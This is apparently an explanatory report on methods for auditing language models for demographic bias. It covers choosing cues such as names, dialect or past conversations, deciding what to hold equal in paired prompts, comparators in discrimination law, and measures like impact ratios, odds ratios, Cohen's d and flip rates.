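Cues may give different results because some signal the group more clearly than others. To check this, Tonneau and colleagues gave the models the same prompts and asked them to classify the user as Black, White or unknown. The table shows how often the models classified the user as Black when the cue pointed to a Black user. Ranges span the results for the different lists and collections.

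| Cue | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 2 7B | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit statement | 99.4% | 65.1% | 99.3% |
| Dialect | 14.5% | 0% | 9.7% |
| First name | 4.7–11.2% | 0% | 8.6–35.6% |
| Earlier conversation | 0.1–1.7% | 0% | 0.2% |

These rates are surprisingly low for names. All four models that Morla and colleagues tested identified the race associated with every name, but they saw full names with no other text. "Tyrone Robinson" on its own is a much stronger signal than a note saying "Tyrone" before a question about weight loss. An auditor should therefore test recognition in the same prompts that the audit will use.

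Without this check, a null result is hard to interpret. Vohra and Ravikiran found no significant differences between names, but they did not measure how well their models recognized the names. They acknowledge that weak recognition could have hidden an effect.

A cue can bias a model's answers even when the model does not identify the person's group from it. OLMo 2 never classified a user as Black because of the dialect, yet the dialect changed its answers more than those of the other two models and lowered its salary recommendations by about 8 per cent.

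This can happen because a model's answer depends on all the words in the prompt, whether or not the model infers anything about the writer from them. The dialect versions had a reading level about two-thirds of a school grade lower than the originals, while earlier conversations raised it by about five grades. Reading level predicted the answers in all nine combinations of task and model, even after the researchers accounted for the cue and the model's own guess about race. That guess had an independent effect in seven of the nine. GPT-5.2 recommended $1,239 more to users it classified as Black than to those it classified as White, other things being equal.

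Research on models' internal workings also suggests that recognising a group and stereotyping it are partly separate. In *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, Shan and Mueller (2025) looked for the internal features that led Google's Gemma 2 9B to associate jobs with particular races or genders. Switching some of these features off reduced the stereotypes without making the model worse at inferring race or gender from a name.

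### Real conversations as cues

Kearney and colleagues used the most realistic cue, messages that real users had written. They took 8,011 conversations between 1,396 people and chatbots from PRISM, a dataset whose participants had stated their gender, age, ethnicity and other details. They placed each conversation before questions about medical care, legal rights, government benefits, salaries and politically charged facts. The questions were identical for everyone, and the right answer never depended on who was asking. They tested Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B.

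In some of these areas, the answers to more than half of the questions differed significantly between women and men or between Black and White users. Both models were less likely to tell women than men that they qualified for benefits, but Llama 3 recommended higher salaries to women. Non-White users received lower salary recommendations than White users, although the largest average gap was only slightly more than $400.

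Several features of the design make these results hard to interpret. For medicine and law, Kearney and colleagues selected the questions about which each model was most uncertain, where a small influence can easily change the answer. Most of the Black participants came from Africa, so an apparent difference by race could be a difference by region. The paper's title attributes the results to "the way you talk", but participants chose their own topics, and the method cannot separate the effect of how they talked from the effect of what they talked about.

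*Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues, 2026) largely repeated the experiment with three other models and added a second collection of conversations. It again found significant but small differences between groups. Where salary recommendations differed significantly, the gap between the two groups furthest apart averaged $360 and was at most $571. On the yes-or-no questions, the widest gap was about 2.5 answers in 50. By contrast, individual conversations could move the recommended salary by as much as $20,000.

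The models were also poor at inferring users' characteristics. Kimi K2.6, a large Chinese model, guessed seven characteristics of the PRISM users from their conversations. It beat the baseline of always guessing the largest group on only two, gender and English proficiency.

The topic of the conversation affected salary recommendations much more than the user's group did. Recommendations from Google's Gemma 3 12B differed by an average of $1,494 between two users from the same group who had discussed the same topic, $1,508 between users from different groups, and $1,678 between users from the same group who had discussed different topics.

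Conversations about luxury travel led to higher salary recommendations, and those about job hunting led to lower ones. Younger users talked about job hunting more often, which helps explain why they received slightly lower recommendations. Topic is a proxy for age here, so the gap can appear even if the model doesn't infer anyone's age. But topic explains only part of the effect, because when Neplenbroek and colleagues added it to their statistical models, the estimated influence of group membership typically fell by only about 14 per cent.

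Young users receive the lower recommendation whatever the cause, but the remedy depends on the cause. Neplenbroek and colleagues instructed the models not to base their advice on any characteristics of the user, but this helped only with the political questions.

### Clean cues or realistic ones

Stating the person's group explicitly changes only a few words of the prompt, so the auditor knows what caused any difference in the output. But few people mention their race before asking about a salary, and a model may respond as if the statement were a request to tailor the answer or a sign that the prompt is a test. Revealing the group through an earlier conversation is far more natural, but it changes the length, tone and subject of the text at once. Names and dialect fall between these two methods, both in how natural they are and in how much of the text they change.

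Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026), in *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, measured how much the choice of cue affects an audit's conclusions. They compared six cues in seven models, checking each cue on 24 combinations of a task and a characteristic (gender, age or ethnicity). Answers differed significantly between groups in 20 of the 24 combinations when the user stated the characteristic outright, in nine when the cue was real past conversations, and in one when it was a name in the developer's hidden instructions.

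Explicit statements had different effects from the natural cue, not just stronger ones. Real conversations produced differences in nine cases, and in only two of these did any other cue produce exactly the same differences. On a task about judging who was at fault in a personal dispute, real conversations often led to higher accuracy for Black users than for White users, while explicit statements did the opposite. An explicit label can also change the effect of dialect. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) found that models associated tweets in AAVE with more negative traits, and that naming the dialect made this worse for some traits.

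Weeber and colleagues found very high correlations between their cues, from 0.91 to 0.96. These do not necessarily contradict the results of Tonneau and colleagues, because Weeber and colleagues correlated the answers themselves, while Tonneau and colleagues correlated the changes that each cue caused. A question that nearly always gets a yes will get one under every cue, which raises the correlation between answers even if the cues have different effects.

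The most realistic cue depends on what the auditor is testing. Résumés nearly always include names, so a name is a natural cue for testing screening software, even though it also suggests class. For a chatbot that gives personal advice, a user's earlier conversations are more relevant. An auditor can reduce confounding by comparing conversations on the same topic. One of the two collections that Tonneau and colleagues used allows this because many of its participants began with the same question.

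Tonneau and colleagues recommend using several realistic cues and reporting the result for each, together with the range. Weeber and colleagues also recommend several cues, based on evidence from mostly different models and a wider set of tasks. The case for reporting each cue separately is strong. Opposite effects would cancel out in an average, and the average would mix cues that matter for a particular product with cues its users would never supply.

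Each additional cue, however, adds comparisons, which raises the risk of a false alarm and gives an auditor who wants a striking result more to choose from. Adding another list of names doesn't help, since different lists gave almost identical results. It is better to choose the main cue before testing and treat the others as checks. In an audit of résumé screening, the main cue could be a first name, with several names per group matched for birth decade and popularity. An explicit statement of the person's group could serve as the check. If the model reacts to the statement but not to the names, it may have failed to infer the group from the names.

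## Choosing what to hold equal between the groups

Changing a name in a prompt shows how a model responds to that name. To call the result bias, an auditor needs an argument with several steps, which audits seldom spell out:

1. The two people in the pair are alike in everything relevant to the answer.
2. They differ only in their group.
3. The model gives them different answers.
4. So their group caused the difference.
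5. So the difference is unfair.

Repeated runs can establish that a model's answers differ between groups. Concluding that the difference is bias is harder to defend, even though many social scientists treat paired experiments as the gold standard for detecting discrimination. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025) finds the causal idea behind these experiments in fairness tests for algorithms and in US law.

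### Whether the two people are alike

In 1993, the economists James Heckman and Peter Siegelman reviewed audits in which pairs of Black and White testers applied for jobs in three American cities. Heckman returned to the results in *Detecting Discrimination* (1998).

| City | Paired applications | Same result for both | Only the White tester got the job | Only the Black tester got the job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
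| Chicago | 197 | 85.8% | 9.6% | 4.5% |
| Washington | 241 | 75.1% | 19.1% | 5.8% |
| Denver | 145 | 86.9% | 4.8% | 8.3% |

Heckman saw only a slight preference for White applicants in these figures, but the 13-point gap in Washington is not slight. The results also varied widely between pairs of testers. In one Denver pair, the White tester got five jobs that the Black tester didn't, while in another, the Black tester got ten that the White tester didn't. The reverse never happened in either pair. Employers probably noticed differences between the testers other than race.

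Written applications from invented people solve this problem, because employers never meet a tester whose charm or nervousness could affect their decision. But employers still have to guess what the application leaves out, and they may guess differently for different groups. Neumark (2012), in *Detecting Discrimination in Audit and Correspondence Studies*, separates guesses about a group's average from guesses about how much its members vary.

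Employers' assumptions about group averages do little harm to the audit. If an employer assumes that women are on average less committed to the job, the audit will find a gap between men and women. Neumark counts this gap as discrimination because US law forbids employers to make such assumptions about race or sex.

Guesses about variation are more troublesome. Suppose an employer interviews anyone who seems likely to be good enough, and believes that the qualities a résumé doesn't show are equal on average in groups A and B but vary more in group B. With the variances from Heckman's illustration (1 for group A and 2.25 for group B), an applicant whose résumé is one point below the required standard has a 16 per cent chance of being good enough in group A and a 25 per cent chance in group B. For a résumé one point above the standard, the chances are 84 and 75 per cent. An applicant with a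 weak résumé needs unusually good hidden qualities to make up for it, and these are more common in group B. Unusually bad hidden qualities are also more common in group B, so its applicants with strong résumés are more likely to fall short. An employer who applies the same standard to everyone will therefore seem to favour group B if the auditor sends weak résumés, and group A if the auditor sends strong ones.

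Neumark proposed a correction for studies that include both better and worse résumés. In his model, the probability of an interview is Φ((βX − c)/σ), where X is the quality of the résumé, β is how much that quality counts, c is the standard, σ is the spread of hidden qualities in the applicant's group, and Φ converts the result into a probability. A better résumé helps a group with a small σ more than a group with a large σ. If β is the same for both groups, the auditor can use this difference to estimate how their spreads differ, and then estimate discrimination separately. When researchers applied the correction to published studies, the housing results held up, but in about half of the labour-market cases the estimated discrimination fell to near zero or lost statistical significance.

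It is unclear whether a language model behaves like Heckman's employer, but an auditor can easily check by submitting each application at several levels of quality. If the gap between groups reverses between weak and strong résumés, a difference in assumed spread is a plausible explanation. Asking for a salary instead of a yes or no also helps, because the problem comes from the cut-off. When the outcome rises steadily with an applicant's expected value, only the averages matter.

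### Whether anything else changes with the group

Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, makes a more radical objection. She argues that an audit cannot, even in principle, change a person's apparent race and nothing else. In her view, race is a system of social meanings that affects how people interpret everything else about a person, unlike freckles, which could appear or disappear without changing the rest. Her title refers to a 1984 television sketch in which Murphy, a Black comedian, puts on white make-up and easily gets a $50,000 bank loan without collateral. Audits seem to attempt the same change more rigorously.

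Kohler-Hausmann's best example is a high-school diploma. An auditor can put the same diploma on a Black and a White applicant's résumé. But segregation and neglect left many Black neighbourhoods with worse schools, so an employer may think the diploma is worth less when the applicant is Black. The auditor could name a mostly White school on both résumés, but the employer may then make other assumptions about the Black applicant, for instance about affirmative action. Naming an integrated school isn't neutral either, because such schools are unusual in many cities. Kohler-Hausmann concludes that no race-neutral way of presenting the qualification exists. She suggests that asking what would happen if only race changed is like asking what would happen to a country if it became Uruguay instead of Germany but kept its history, language and institutions. She writes mainly about race and expects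 the argument to need some changes for sex.

In one standard account of causation, a cause must be something an experimenter could apply or withhold, so a person's race or sex can't count as one. Greiner and Rubin (2011), in *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics*, replied that researchers can study perceptions of these traits instead. An audit then tests how a decision-maker responds to a signal of the trait. Greiner, in *Timing Is Everything*, suggests treating the moment when the decision-maker first perceives the trait as the start of the experiment. The auditor can hold equal whatever was settled before that moment, such as a diploma. Anything the decision-maker does or writes down afterwards may be an effect of the signal.

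Kohler-Hausmann thinks this only moves the problem into the decision-maker's mind, because an employer doesn't first perceive a neutral applicant and then add a race. In *What is perceived when race is perceived and why it matters*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann develop this answer by arguing that people perceive race together with other features that bear on the decision.

Greiner and Rubin's reply works better for language models than for employers, because an auditor who changes one word in a prompt can be confident that the change caused any consistent difference. But this only establishes the effect of the word. If a model rates Jamal below Greg, the audit does not show whether the model treats Jamal's diploma as worth less or rates Black applicants lower whatever their schooling.

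Kohler-Hausmann still thinks audits can provide strong evidence of discrimination, because most people agree that two applicants who present the same credentials in the same way should get the same response. In her view, the result counts as evidence of discrimination because of that moral judgement, which a statistical method cannot supply. Her objection is therefore most useful when the auditor is deciding what to put in the two prompts. The same words can mean different things for each applicant, so the auditor needs knowledge of the groups to choose words that mean the same for both.

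### Controlling for too little or too much

Auditors who write pairs of prompts hold a factor equal by copying it from one prompt to the other, while those who work from real records have to compare people who share the factor or adjust for it statistically. With either method, the choice of factors can create or hide a gap between the groups.

In an invented example, an employer uses a model that suggests starting salaries by adding $5,000 to each applicant's previous salary. Previous employers paid men $40,000 plus $2,000 for each year of experience, and paid women $4,000 less than men with the same experience. The men who apply have ten years of experience on average, and the women have eight.

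| What the auditor holds equal | Suggested salary, men | Suggested salary, women | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $65,000 | $57,000 | $8,000 |
| Experience (ten years) | $65,000 | $61,000 | $4,000 |
| Previous salary ($60,000) | $65,000 | $65,000 | $0 |

Half of the $8,000 gap comes from the men's extra experience. An auditor who ignored experience would introduce omitted-variable bias, the error of leaving out a factor that affects the outcome and differs between the groups. This auditor would have found a $4,000 gap even if previous employers had paid women fairly.

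Holding previous salary equal causes the opposite error, included-variable bias. The auditor controls for something that unfair treatment has already affected, so the effect of that treatment disappears from the results. In the example, a woman needed twelve years of experience to reach a salary of $60,000, while a man needed ten. Comparing the two as equals hides that she has earned less than he has for the same work.

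A paired audit can make this error too. When Salinas and colleagues included a lawyer's previous salary in the prompt, the gap between White men and Black women became much smaller. This suggests that GPT-4 added little bias of its own when it had a figure to start from. But the test gave everyone the same previous salary, while real applicants' salaries differ. An employer who entered those salaries could pass on years of underpayment, even with a model that had done well in the audit.

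Whether to control for experience is also debatable. If women have less of it because employers were slower to hire them, experience has the same defect as previous salary. Auditors face a similar choice about experience when they test for age bias, and about local wages when they test for location bias.

An auditor can make the choice explicit by drawing a diagram of every route by which a person's group could affect the outcome, then deciding which routes are fair. Phenomenal World (2019), an online publication, describes this approach, known as path-specific effects. In the pay example, an auditor might accept the route through experience and reject the one through previous salary. The auditor can then use statistics to measure the effect along each route, but not to decide which routes are fair. Publishing all three rows of the table and explaining which comparison the auditor considers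 right would be more informative than publishing only one row.

Adding more controls does not always make an audit more accurate. In a 2010 draft of his paper, Neumark describes two groups that are equally productive overall but have different strengths. Suppose group A averages 10 points for schooling and 6 for effort, and group B averages 8 for each. In randomly chosen pairs, both people would average 16 points in total. If the auditor picks pairs with the same schooling, and schooling and effort are unrelated, the person from group B will average 2 more points for effort. An employer who rewards both qualities equally will then seem to favour group B. An auditor who has only some of the relevant facts about real applicants could easily make this mistake.

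### When a difference is justified

Treating people differently because of their group can be fair. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) argue that most tests of language models ignore this. They reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, and found that 32 assumed a fair model should treat all groups alike. A model could do well on those 32 by ignoring groups.

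Wang and colleagues wrote eight benchmarks of 2,000 questions each. In each benchmark, the right answer treats two groups differently on 1,000 questions and alike on the other 1,000. Four benchmarks test facts, including American law. One question asks whether a synagogue hiring an executive director could restrict its search to Reform Jews or to Presbyterians, and the right answer is Reform Jews. The other four test value judgements, such as whether a Lakota tribal member or a White American should avoid wearing a war bonnet to a costume party.

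They scored the models in two ways. Difference awareness is the share of questions calling for a distinction on which the model picks the right group. Contextual awareness checks that the model doesn't distinguish between groups everywhere. It is calculated as

correct distinctions ÷ (correct distinctions + distinctions made where the groups should be treated alike).

Suppose a model picks the right group on 600 of the 1,000 questions that call for a distinction, and picks one group over the other on 200 of the 1,000 questions that don't. It scores 0.60 for difference awareness and 600 ÷ 800 = 0.75 for contextual awareness. Random guessing would score one third on both.

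The researchers tested ten models in late 2024. Gemma 2 9B and GPT-4o did best on two popular older benchmarks, with near-perfect scores of at least 0.95, but they seldom scored above 0.75 on the new ones. More capable models had better contextual awareness but no better difference awareness. Wang and colleagues suspect that difference awareness depends more on how developers train a model to behave than on how capable it is.

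The researchers gave three of the larger models four kinds of fairness instruction from earlier work, such as a request to avoid bias and stereotypes, and difference awareness fell in nearly every case. A model that had correctly identified women as overrepresented in an occupation would then answer that neither sex was. Instructions that encouraged models to notice differences improved difference awareness, but the models also made more distinctions where they shouldn't have.

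These benchmarks are a limited guide to which differences are justified. They use multiple-choice questions, which may not predict how a model gives advice, and they leave out medical reasons for treating groups differently. Their value judgements are also open to dispute. One benchmark tests whether a model thinks more should be done to increase a group's representation in an occupation, and opponents of affirmative action would reject some of the answers marked correct. Wang and colleagues recognise this and advise against averaging the eight scores.

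*Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) offers a different explanation for the low scores. Models may be able to recognise relevant differences but fall back on equal treatment when they have to identify a difference and decide what follows from it at the same time. The researchers first asked the model which differences mattered, then asked for a decision. Across ten models and four benchmarks, this worked significantly better than asking for both at once. If they are right, an audit's results depend partly on how the auditor words the question.

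An auditor who counts every difference as bias will give a perfect score to a model that ignores sex when explaining who can be drafted into the US military. It would be better to decide before testing which questions should get the same answer for each group and which should get different ones, and to publish the reasons. Nearly everyone would expect salary advice to be the same for two equally qualified people. Health questions are harder to classify because sex and age are often medically relevant.

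### Choosing a reference group

The size of a gap depends on the reference group. In Salinas and colleagues' bicycle test, the offer to Black women was $165 below the offer to White men, but only $52.50 below the average of the four groups.

**The majority group.** Many audits use White people or men as the reference group. This choice is easy to explain, and the auditor can make it in advance. But it can suggest that the majority's treatment is correct, which is doubtful when, for example, the majority's bicycle offer may be too high. The majority may also not be the best-treated group. In Gao and colleagues' hiring tests, several newer models favoured Black names. For gender or country, it is often unclear which group is the majority.

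An auditor can compare every group with the best-treated one, as New York City's impact ratio does. This shows the largest shortfall, but it means the auditor picks the reference group after seeing the results. With twenty groups, the one at the top is probably there partly by luck, so all the others will look worse off than they are. An auditor can avoid this by using one round of tests to choose the reference group and a fresh round to measure the gaps.

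**The average** is a convenient standard when an audit covers many countries or age bands and no single one is an obvious choice. However, it changes with the groups the auditor includes and the weight the auditor gives each, and one unusual group can distort it. In the bicycle example, the high offer to White men put the other three groups below average, although those three received similar offers.

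A prompt that mentions no group isn't a neutral baseline, so it can't reliably show whether a salary gap arises because the model raises men's offers or lowers women's. *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* (Geiger, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2024) included such a prompt, and its results show why the prompt isn't neutral.

Researchers asked four versions of ChatGPT, all now long out of date, what opening salary a new graduate joining Google should propose. Half the prompts were written from the graduate's perspective and half from the employer's. In the graduate's version, a sentence gave the person's pronouns as he/him, she/her or they/them, or was left out. Combining these options with 50 university conditions and 19 conditions for the graduate's major produced 7,600 prompts. The researchers submitted each prompt 13 times to each model, for a total of 98,800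 submissions per model.

The ten largest gaps between pronoun conditions all came from the graduate's prompts, and eight of them involved the version with no pronouns. If that version were like any other, one would expect about five, because half of the possible comparisons involve it. The largest gap, $3,936, was between graduates who gave their pronouns as they/them and those who gave none.

Leaving out the sentence that states a person's pronouns removes more than their gender, because many people never state their pronouns and doing so may suggest something about their age, politics or workplace. In the employer's prompts, the researchers replaced "she" or "he" with "the candidate". This changed the prompts much less, and the gaps were generally smaller. Tonneau and colleagues had a similar problem with names, because most of the change in the answers came from adding any name at all.

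A model may also fill in the missing information. If it treats an engineer whose gender isn't stated much as it would a man, the results for the version with no group will resemble those for the male version. Women will then appear to receive a penalty, though the auditor could equally well describe the gap as a bonus for men. Replacing the cue with an irrelevant detail, instead of deleting it, keeps the prompts similar in length but doesn't remove the model's default assumptions, so the result is best treated as one more condition to compare.

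### Using an unprotected attribute as a yardstick

A gap of $1,000 is hard to judge on its own. Geiger and colleagues therefore also varied the university and the main subject, which employers commonly consider and discrimination law doesn't protect. The table shows how much changes to the prompt moved the recommended salary, averaged over the four models except in the last row.

| Change to the prompt | Effect on the recommended salary |
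|---|---|
| He/him instead of she/her (graduate's prompts) | about +$1,000 |
| Hogwarts, the fictional school of wizardry, instead of no university | +$1,397 |
| "Xyzzy", a nonsense subject, instead of no subject | −$2,030 |
| Harvard instead of no university | +$7,100 |
| Computer science instead of history | +$18,549 |
| The graduate asks instead of the employer | +$4,321 to +$22,907, depending on the model |

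The gender gap was small by this measure, about 1 per cent of the salary, and was not statistically significant in the employer's prompts for any of the models. It was smaller than the effect of a degree from a school that doesn't exist. Choosing one version of ChatGPT over another could change the recommendation by more than $20,000.

The comparison helps show how sensitive a model is to details in general. If nonsense changes the salary by $2,000, a $1,000 gap between men and women may be part of a wider instability. The gap can still do harm, because it favoured men in all four models in the graduate's prompts, and a consistent 1 per cent adds up over many users. Geiger and colleagues therefore tested whether gender had any effect, since it should have none, but estimated the size of the effect for university and subject without assuming that it should be zero.

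The yardstick also depends on what the auditor chooses to measure. Comparing computer science with history gives a much larger figure than comparing it with data science, which makes the gender gap look more trivial. An unprotected attribute can also be a proxy for a protected one. Both versions of GPT-3.5 ranked all but one of the historically Black colleges and universities in the lower half of the list, and all three tribal colleges near the bottom. Gender Studies and Black Studies lowered the recommended salary by about $11,700 and $9,700 respectively. An auditor who used these as examples of ordinary, acceptable variation might be measuring one possible bias against another. A nonsense attribute is safer because no one could defend the model's reaction to it.

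### How courts choose a comparator

In discrimination cases, a comparator is the person with whom a court compares the complainant. American courts often ask what would have happened if the complainant had belonged to another group. Phenomenal World quotes the decision in *Carson v. Bethlehem Steel*, where the court asked whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee's race had been different and "everything else had been the same". Since no employee has an exact double of another race, courts look for someone "similarly situated", and the outcome can depend on how similar that person has to be.

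Kohler-Hausmann describes a case that the US Department of Justice brought against the sheriff of Alamance County, North Carolina, for discriminating against Latino drivers. An expert analysed 20,059 traffic stop records to see whether Latino drivers were more likely than other drivers to be cited or arrested, controlling for the factors in the records, including the reason for the stop. The judge wanted controls for other factors too, such as how serious the driver's conduct was and how the driver behaved towards the officer, and ruled against the department in 2015.

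The judge reasonably worried about omitted variables, since a dangerous driver should expect a harsher response than a careless one. But some of the controls he wanted risk included-variable bias. An officer judges a driver's attitude after seeing who the driver is, and may describe the same behaviour as hostile in one person and nervous in another. Greiner's timing rule would exclude anything the officer observed or recorded after seeing who the driver is. Strictly requiring similar comparators can therefore hide the discrimination the court is looking for.

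Paired prompts avoid much of this difficulty because the auditor can create the comparator instead of searching for one. American courts have accepted similar tests of employers, and Neumark notes that organisations running audit or correspondence studies can file discrimination claims based on their findings. EU equality law also allows a hypothetical comparator, since treatment can be compared with how another person would be treated in a comparable situation.

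Claims of disparate impact instead require comparing the results of whole groups. In the invented pay example, a court would start from the gap in suggested salaries between women and men, without first matching them on previous salary. It would then ask the employer to justify using previous salary at all.

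## Measures for decisions, scores and sums of money

Suppose an auditor gives a screening model 100 job applications twice, once with a man's name and once with a woman's. The model shortlists 40 applications in both versions, 20 only in the male version and 5 only in the female version. It rejects the other 35 in both. (The example is invented, as are the details added to it below.)

| | Female version shortlisted | Female version rejected | Total |
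|---|---|---|---|
| Male version shortlisted | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Male version rejected | 5 | 35 | 40 |
| Total | 45 | 55 | 100 |

The model shortlists 60 per cent of the male versions and 45 per cent of the female versions. An auditor can calculate several measures from these results, each suited to a different question. In the formulas, M and F are the shares of male and female versions that the model shortlists.

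| Measure | Formula | Result | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in rates | M − F | 15 points | How many more men than women, per 100 of each, get onto the shortlist? |
| Impact ratio | F ÷ M (the group's rate ÷ the highest group's rate) | 0.75 | How does a group's rate compare with that of the best-treated group? |
| Odds ratio | [M ÷ (1 − M)] ÷ [F ÷ (1 − F)] | 1.83 | How many times higher are men's odds of being shortlisted? |
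| Flip rate | pairs with different decisions ÷ all pairs | 25% | How often does changing the name change the decision? |

### Differences, ratios and odds

The difference in rates is the easiest measure to convert into numbers of people. If 1,000 women applied and the model treated them as it did in the test, about 150 fewer would reach the shortlist than if they had men's names.

The impact ratio depends on which outcome the auditor counts. When 45 per cent of women and 60 per cent of men are shortlisted, women are 25 per cent less likely than men to be shortlisted (45 ÷ 60 = 0.75) but 37.5 per cent more likely to be rejected (55 ÷ 40 = 1.375). A vendor could accurately quote the first figure and a campaigner the second. The gap between the rates for women and men is 15 percentage points for both outcomes.

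Ratios are most misleading when an outcome is rare. If a model shortlists 2 per cent of men and 1 per cent of women, the impact ratio is 0.5, which sounds severe, but the gap is one percentage point. A ratio can also hide a disparity, which is more dangerous. If a model approves 99 per cent of men and 98 per cent of women for a benefit, the impact ratio is 0.99, although women are refused twice as often. An auditor should therefore publish both groups' rates alongside any ratio.

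The odds ratio avoids part of this problem. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so men's odds of being shortlisted are 60 to 40, or 1.5, and women's are 45 to 55, or 0.82. Dividing men's odds by women's gives an odds ratio of 1.83. Counting rejections instead gives 1 ÷ 1.83, a gap of the same strength in the other direction. Odds ratios also come directly out of logistic regression, the usual statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes. But they are easy to misread. Men in this example are 33 per cent more likely than women to be shortlisted (60 ÷ 45 = 1.33), not 83 per cent, as the odds ratio might suggest.

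### The four-fifths rule

The best-known threshold for the impact ratio comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and three other federal bodies adopted in 1978. Under the guidelines (EEOC, 2024), federal agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, the guidelines' term for disparate impact. The ratio of 0.75 in the example falls below this threshold, but it would have been exactly 0.8, enough to pass, if the model had shortlisted three more women.

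The rule has two exceptions. A smaller gap can still count if it is significant "in both statistical and practical terms", and a larger one may not count if it rests on small numbers and isn't statistically significant. For example, shortlisting three of five men and two of five women gives a ratio of 0.67, but shortlisting one more woman would close the gap.

The gap that the four-fifths threshold allows also depends on the share of people a model selects. If the model selects 90 per cent of the best-treated group, the rate for another group can be up to 18 percentage points lower without breaching the threshold. If it selects 10 per cent, the limit is 2 points.

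The guidelines cover race, sex and ethnicity. They expressly exclude the federal law on age discrimination and don't mention where applicants live. An auditor can still calculate an impact ratio for older applicants or for people in a particular region, but shouldn't present 0.8 as the legal limit for those groups.

In *Title VII and AI* (2023), the EEOC discussed how the existing guidelines on adverse impact might apply to AI selection tools. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel has since concluded, in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (9 June 2026), that these guidelines are unconstitutional because they base liability on unequal results alone and push employers towards race-based decisions. In its view, a claimant must show that the challenged practice itself caused the gap, and that an equally effective alternative would cause a smaller one.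 If courts agreed, an impact ratio from hiring records would carry less weight, and a paired test might carry more because it isolates the effect of one change.

The federal government's personnel office removed references to the guidelines from its regulations on 31 July, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations*. The National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) says the EEOC plans to withdraw its interpretive guidelines in a final rule projected for November 2026, which would take effect in January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal went to the White House for review.

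Title VII would remain in force if the guidelines were withdrawn. As the National Law Review explains, private plaintiffs and state agencies could still bring disparate-impact claims. New York City's separate law would still require auditors to calculate impact ratios.

### Scores and sums of money

Many models produce a score or a salary instead of a yes or no. Suppose the screening model shortlisted applications by a score out of 100, and the male versions averaged 62 and the female versions 58. The difference in means is 62 − 58 = 4 points. With paired prompts, an auditor can get the same figure by subtracting one score from the other within each pair and averaging the results. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) does this by comparing each altered application with its original.

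A difference in means keeps the original units, so a result about money is easy to understand, such as a model recommending $2,000 less for women on average. But $2,000 is 5 per cent of a $40,000 salary and only 1 per cent of a $200,000 one, so an audit covering many occupations should also report percentages. It should report medians too, because the mean is sensitive to extreme answers. If a model recommends $1,000,000 instead of $100,000 once in a hundred answers, that mistake raises the mean by $9,000.

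It is harder to compare 4 points on one model's scale with $2,000 on another's. Cohen's d, the standardised difference, puts them on a common scale by dividing the difference in means by the standard deviation, which measures how widely the individual results are spread:

d = (mean for men − mean for women) ÷ standard deviation

If the standard deviation of the scores is 10 points, d is 4 ÷ 10, or 0.4. By a common convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

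This convention is a poor guide to harm, because the spread depends partly on which résumés the auditor chose. If all 100 résumés had been very similar, the standard deviation might have been 2 points, and the same 4-point gap would have given a d of 2. Some researchers instead divide by the standard deviation of the differences within pairs, which is usually smaller. If that were 7 points here, d would be 0.57. A published d is therefore hard to interpret unless the auditor states which standard deviation they used.

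For rates, the equivalent is Cohen's h:

h = 2 × arcsin(√M) − 2 × arcsin(√F)

For the same gap between two rates, Cohen's h is larger when the rates are close to 0 or 100 per cent. Rates of 60 and 45 per cent give an h of 0.30, while rates of 16 and 1 per cent, also 15 points apart, give 0.62.

When a model ranks applicants, a small change in score can move an applicant many places or none. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* therefore also measures the mean absolute rank change, which is the average number of places an application moves when the cue changes. It divides this by the length of the shortlist, because moving three places matters more on a shortlist of five than on one of fifty. Since the measure counts moves up and down alike, it can't show which group gains.

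### Flip rates and their direction

The rates of 60 and 45 per cent don't determine the flip rate. If every shortlisted woman had also made the shortlist as a man, only 15 decisions would have changed. At the other extreme, the model could have shortlisted 55 applications only as male, 40 only as female and 5 in both versions, which would give the same rates but a flip rate of 95 per cent. An auditor therefore has to keep track of the pairs to calculate a flip rate.

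*EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of models that judge how urgently emergency patients need care, measures which sex loses out more often, because a flip rate alone doesn't show this. It divides the number of flips that give the woman too low a priority by the number that do the same to the man. A result of 1 means that neither sex loses out more often. The equivalent for the shortlist is 20 ÷ 5 = 4, so when the name changed the decision, the woman lost her place four times as often as the man.

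This figure is also an odds ratio, the version statisticians use for matched pairs. It is much higher than 1.83 because it leaves out the 75 applications that got the same decision in both versions. It is unreliable when few decisions flip, since two flips in one direction and one in the other give a ratio of 2.

*HALF* (2025) counts a flip in its hiring test whenever the decision for a version with a cue differs from the decision for the version without one, rather than comparing men with women. Since adding any name can change the answer, this method can give high flip rates for both men and women even when the model treats them alike. Flip rates also include decisions that would have changed on a second run of the same prompt, so a flip rate of 25 per cent doesn't necessarily measure the effect of the name alone.

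The flip rate also depends on how many applications are borderline. Suppose the cut-off for the shortlist is 60 and a woman's name always lowers the score by 4 points. An application that scores 62 with a man's name will score 58 with a woman's name and miss the shortlist. One that scores 80 will fall to 76 and stay on it, and one that scores 40 will miss it either way. An auditor who tests mostly very strong or very weak applications will therefore find few flips, even though the model penalises every woman.

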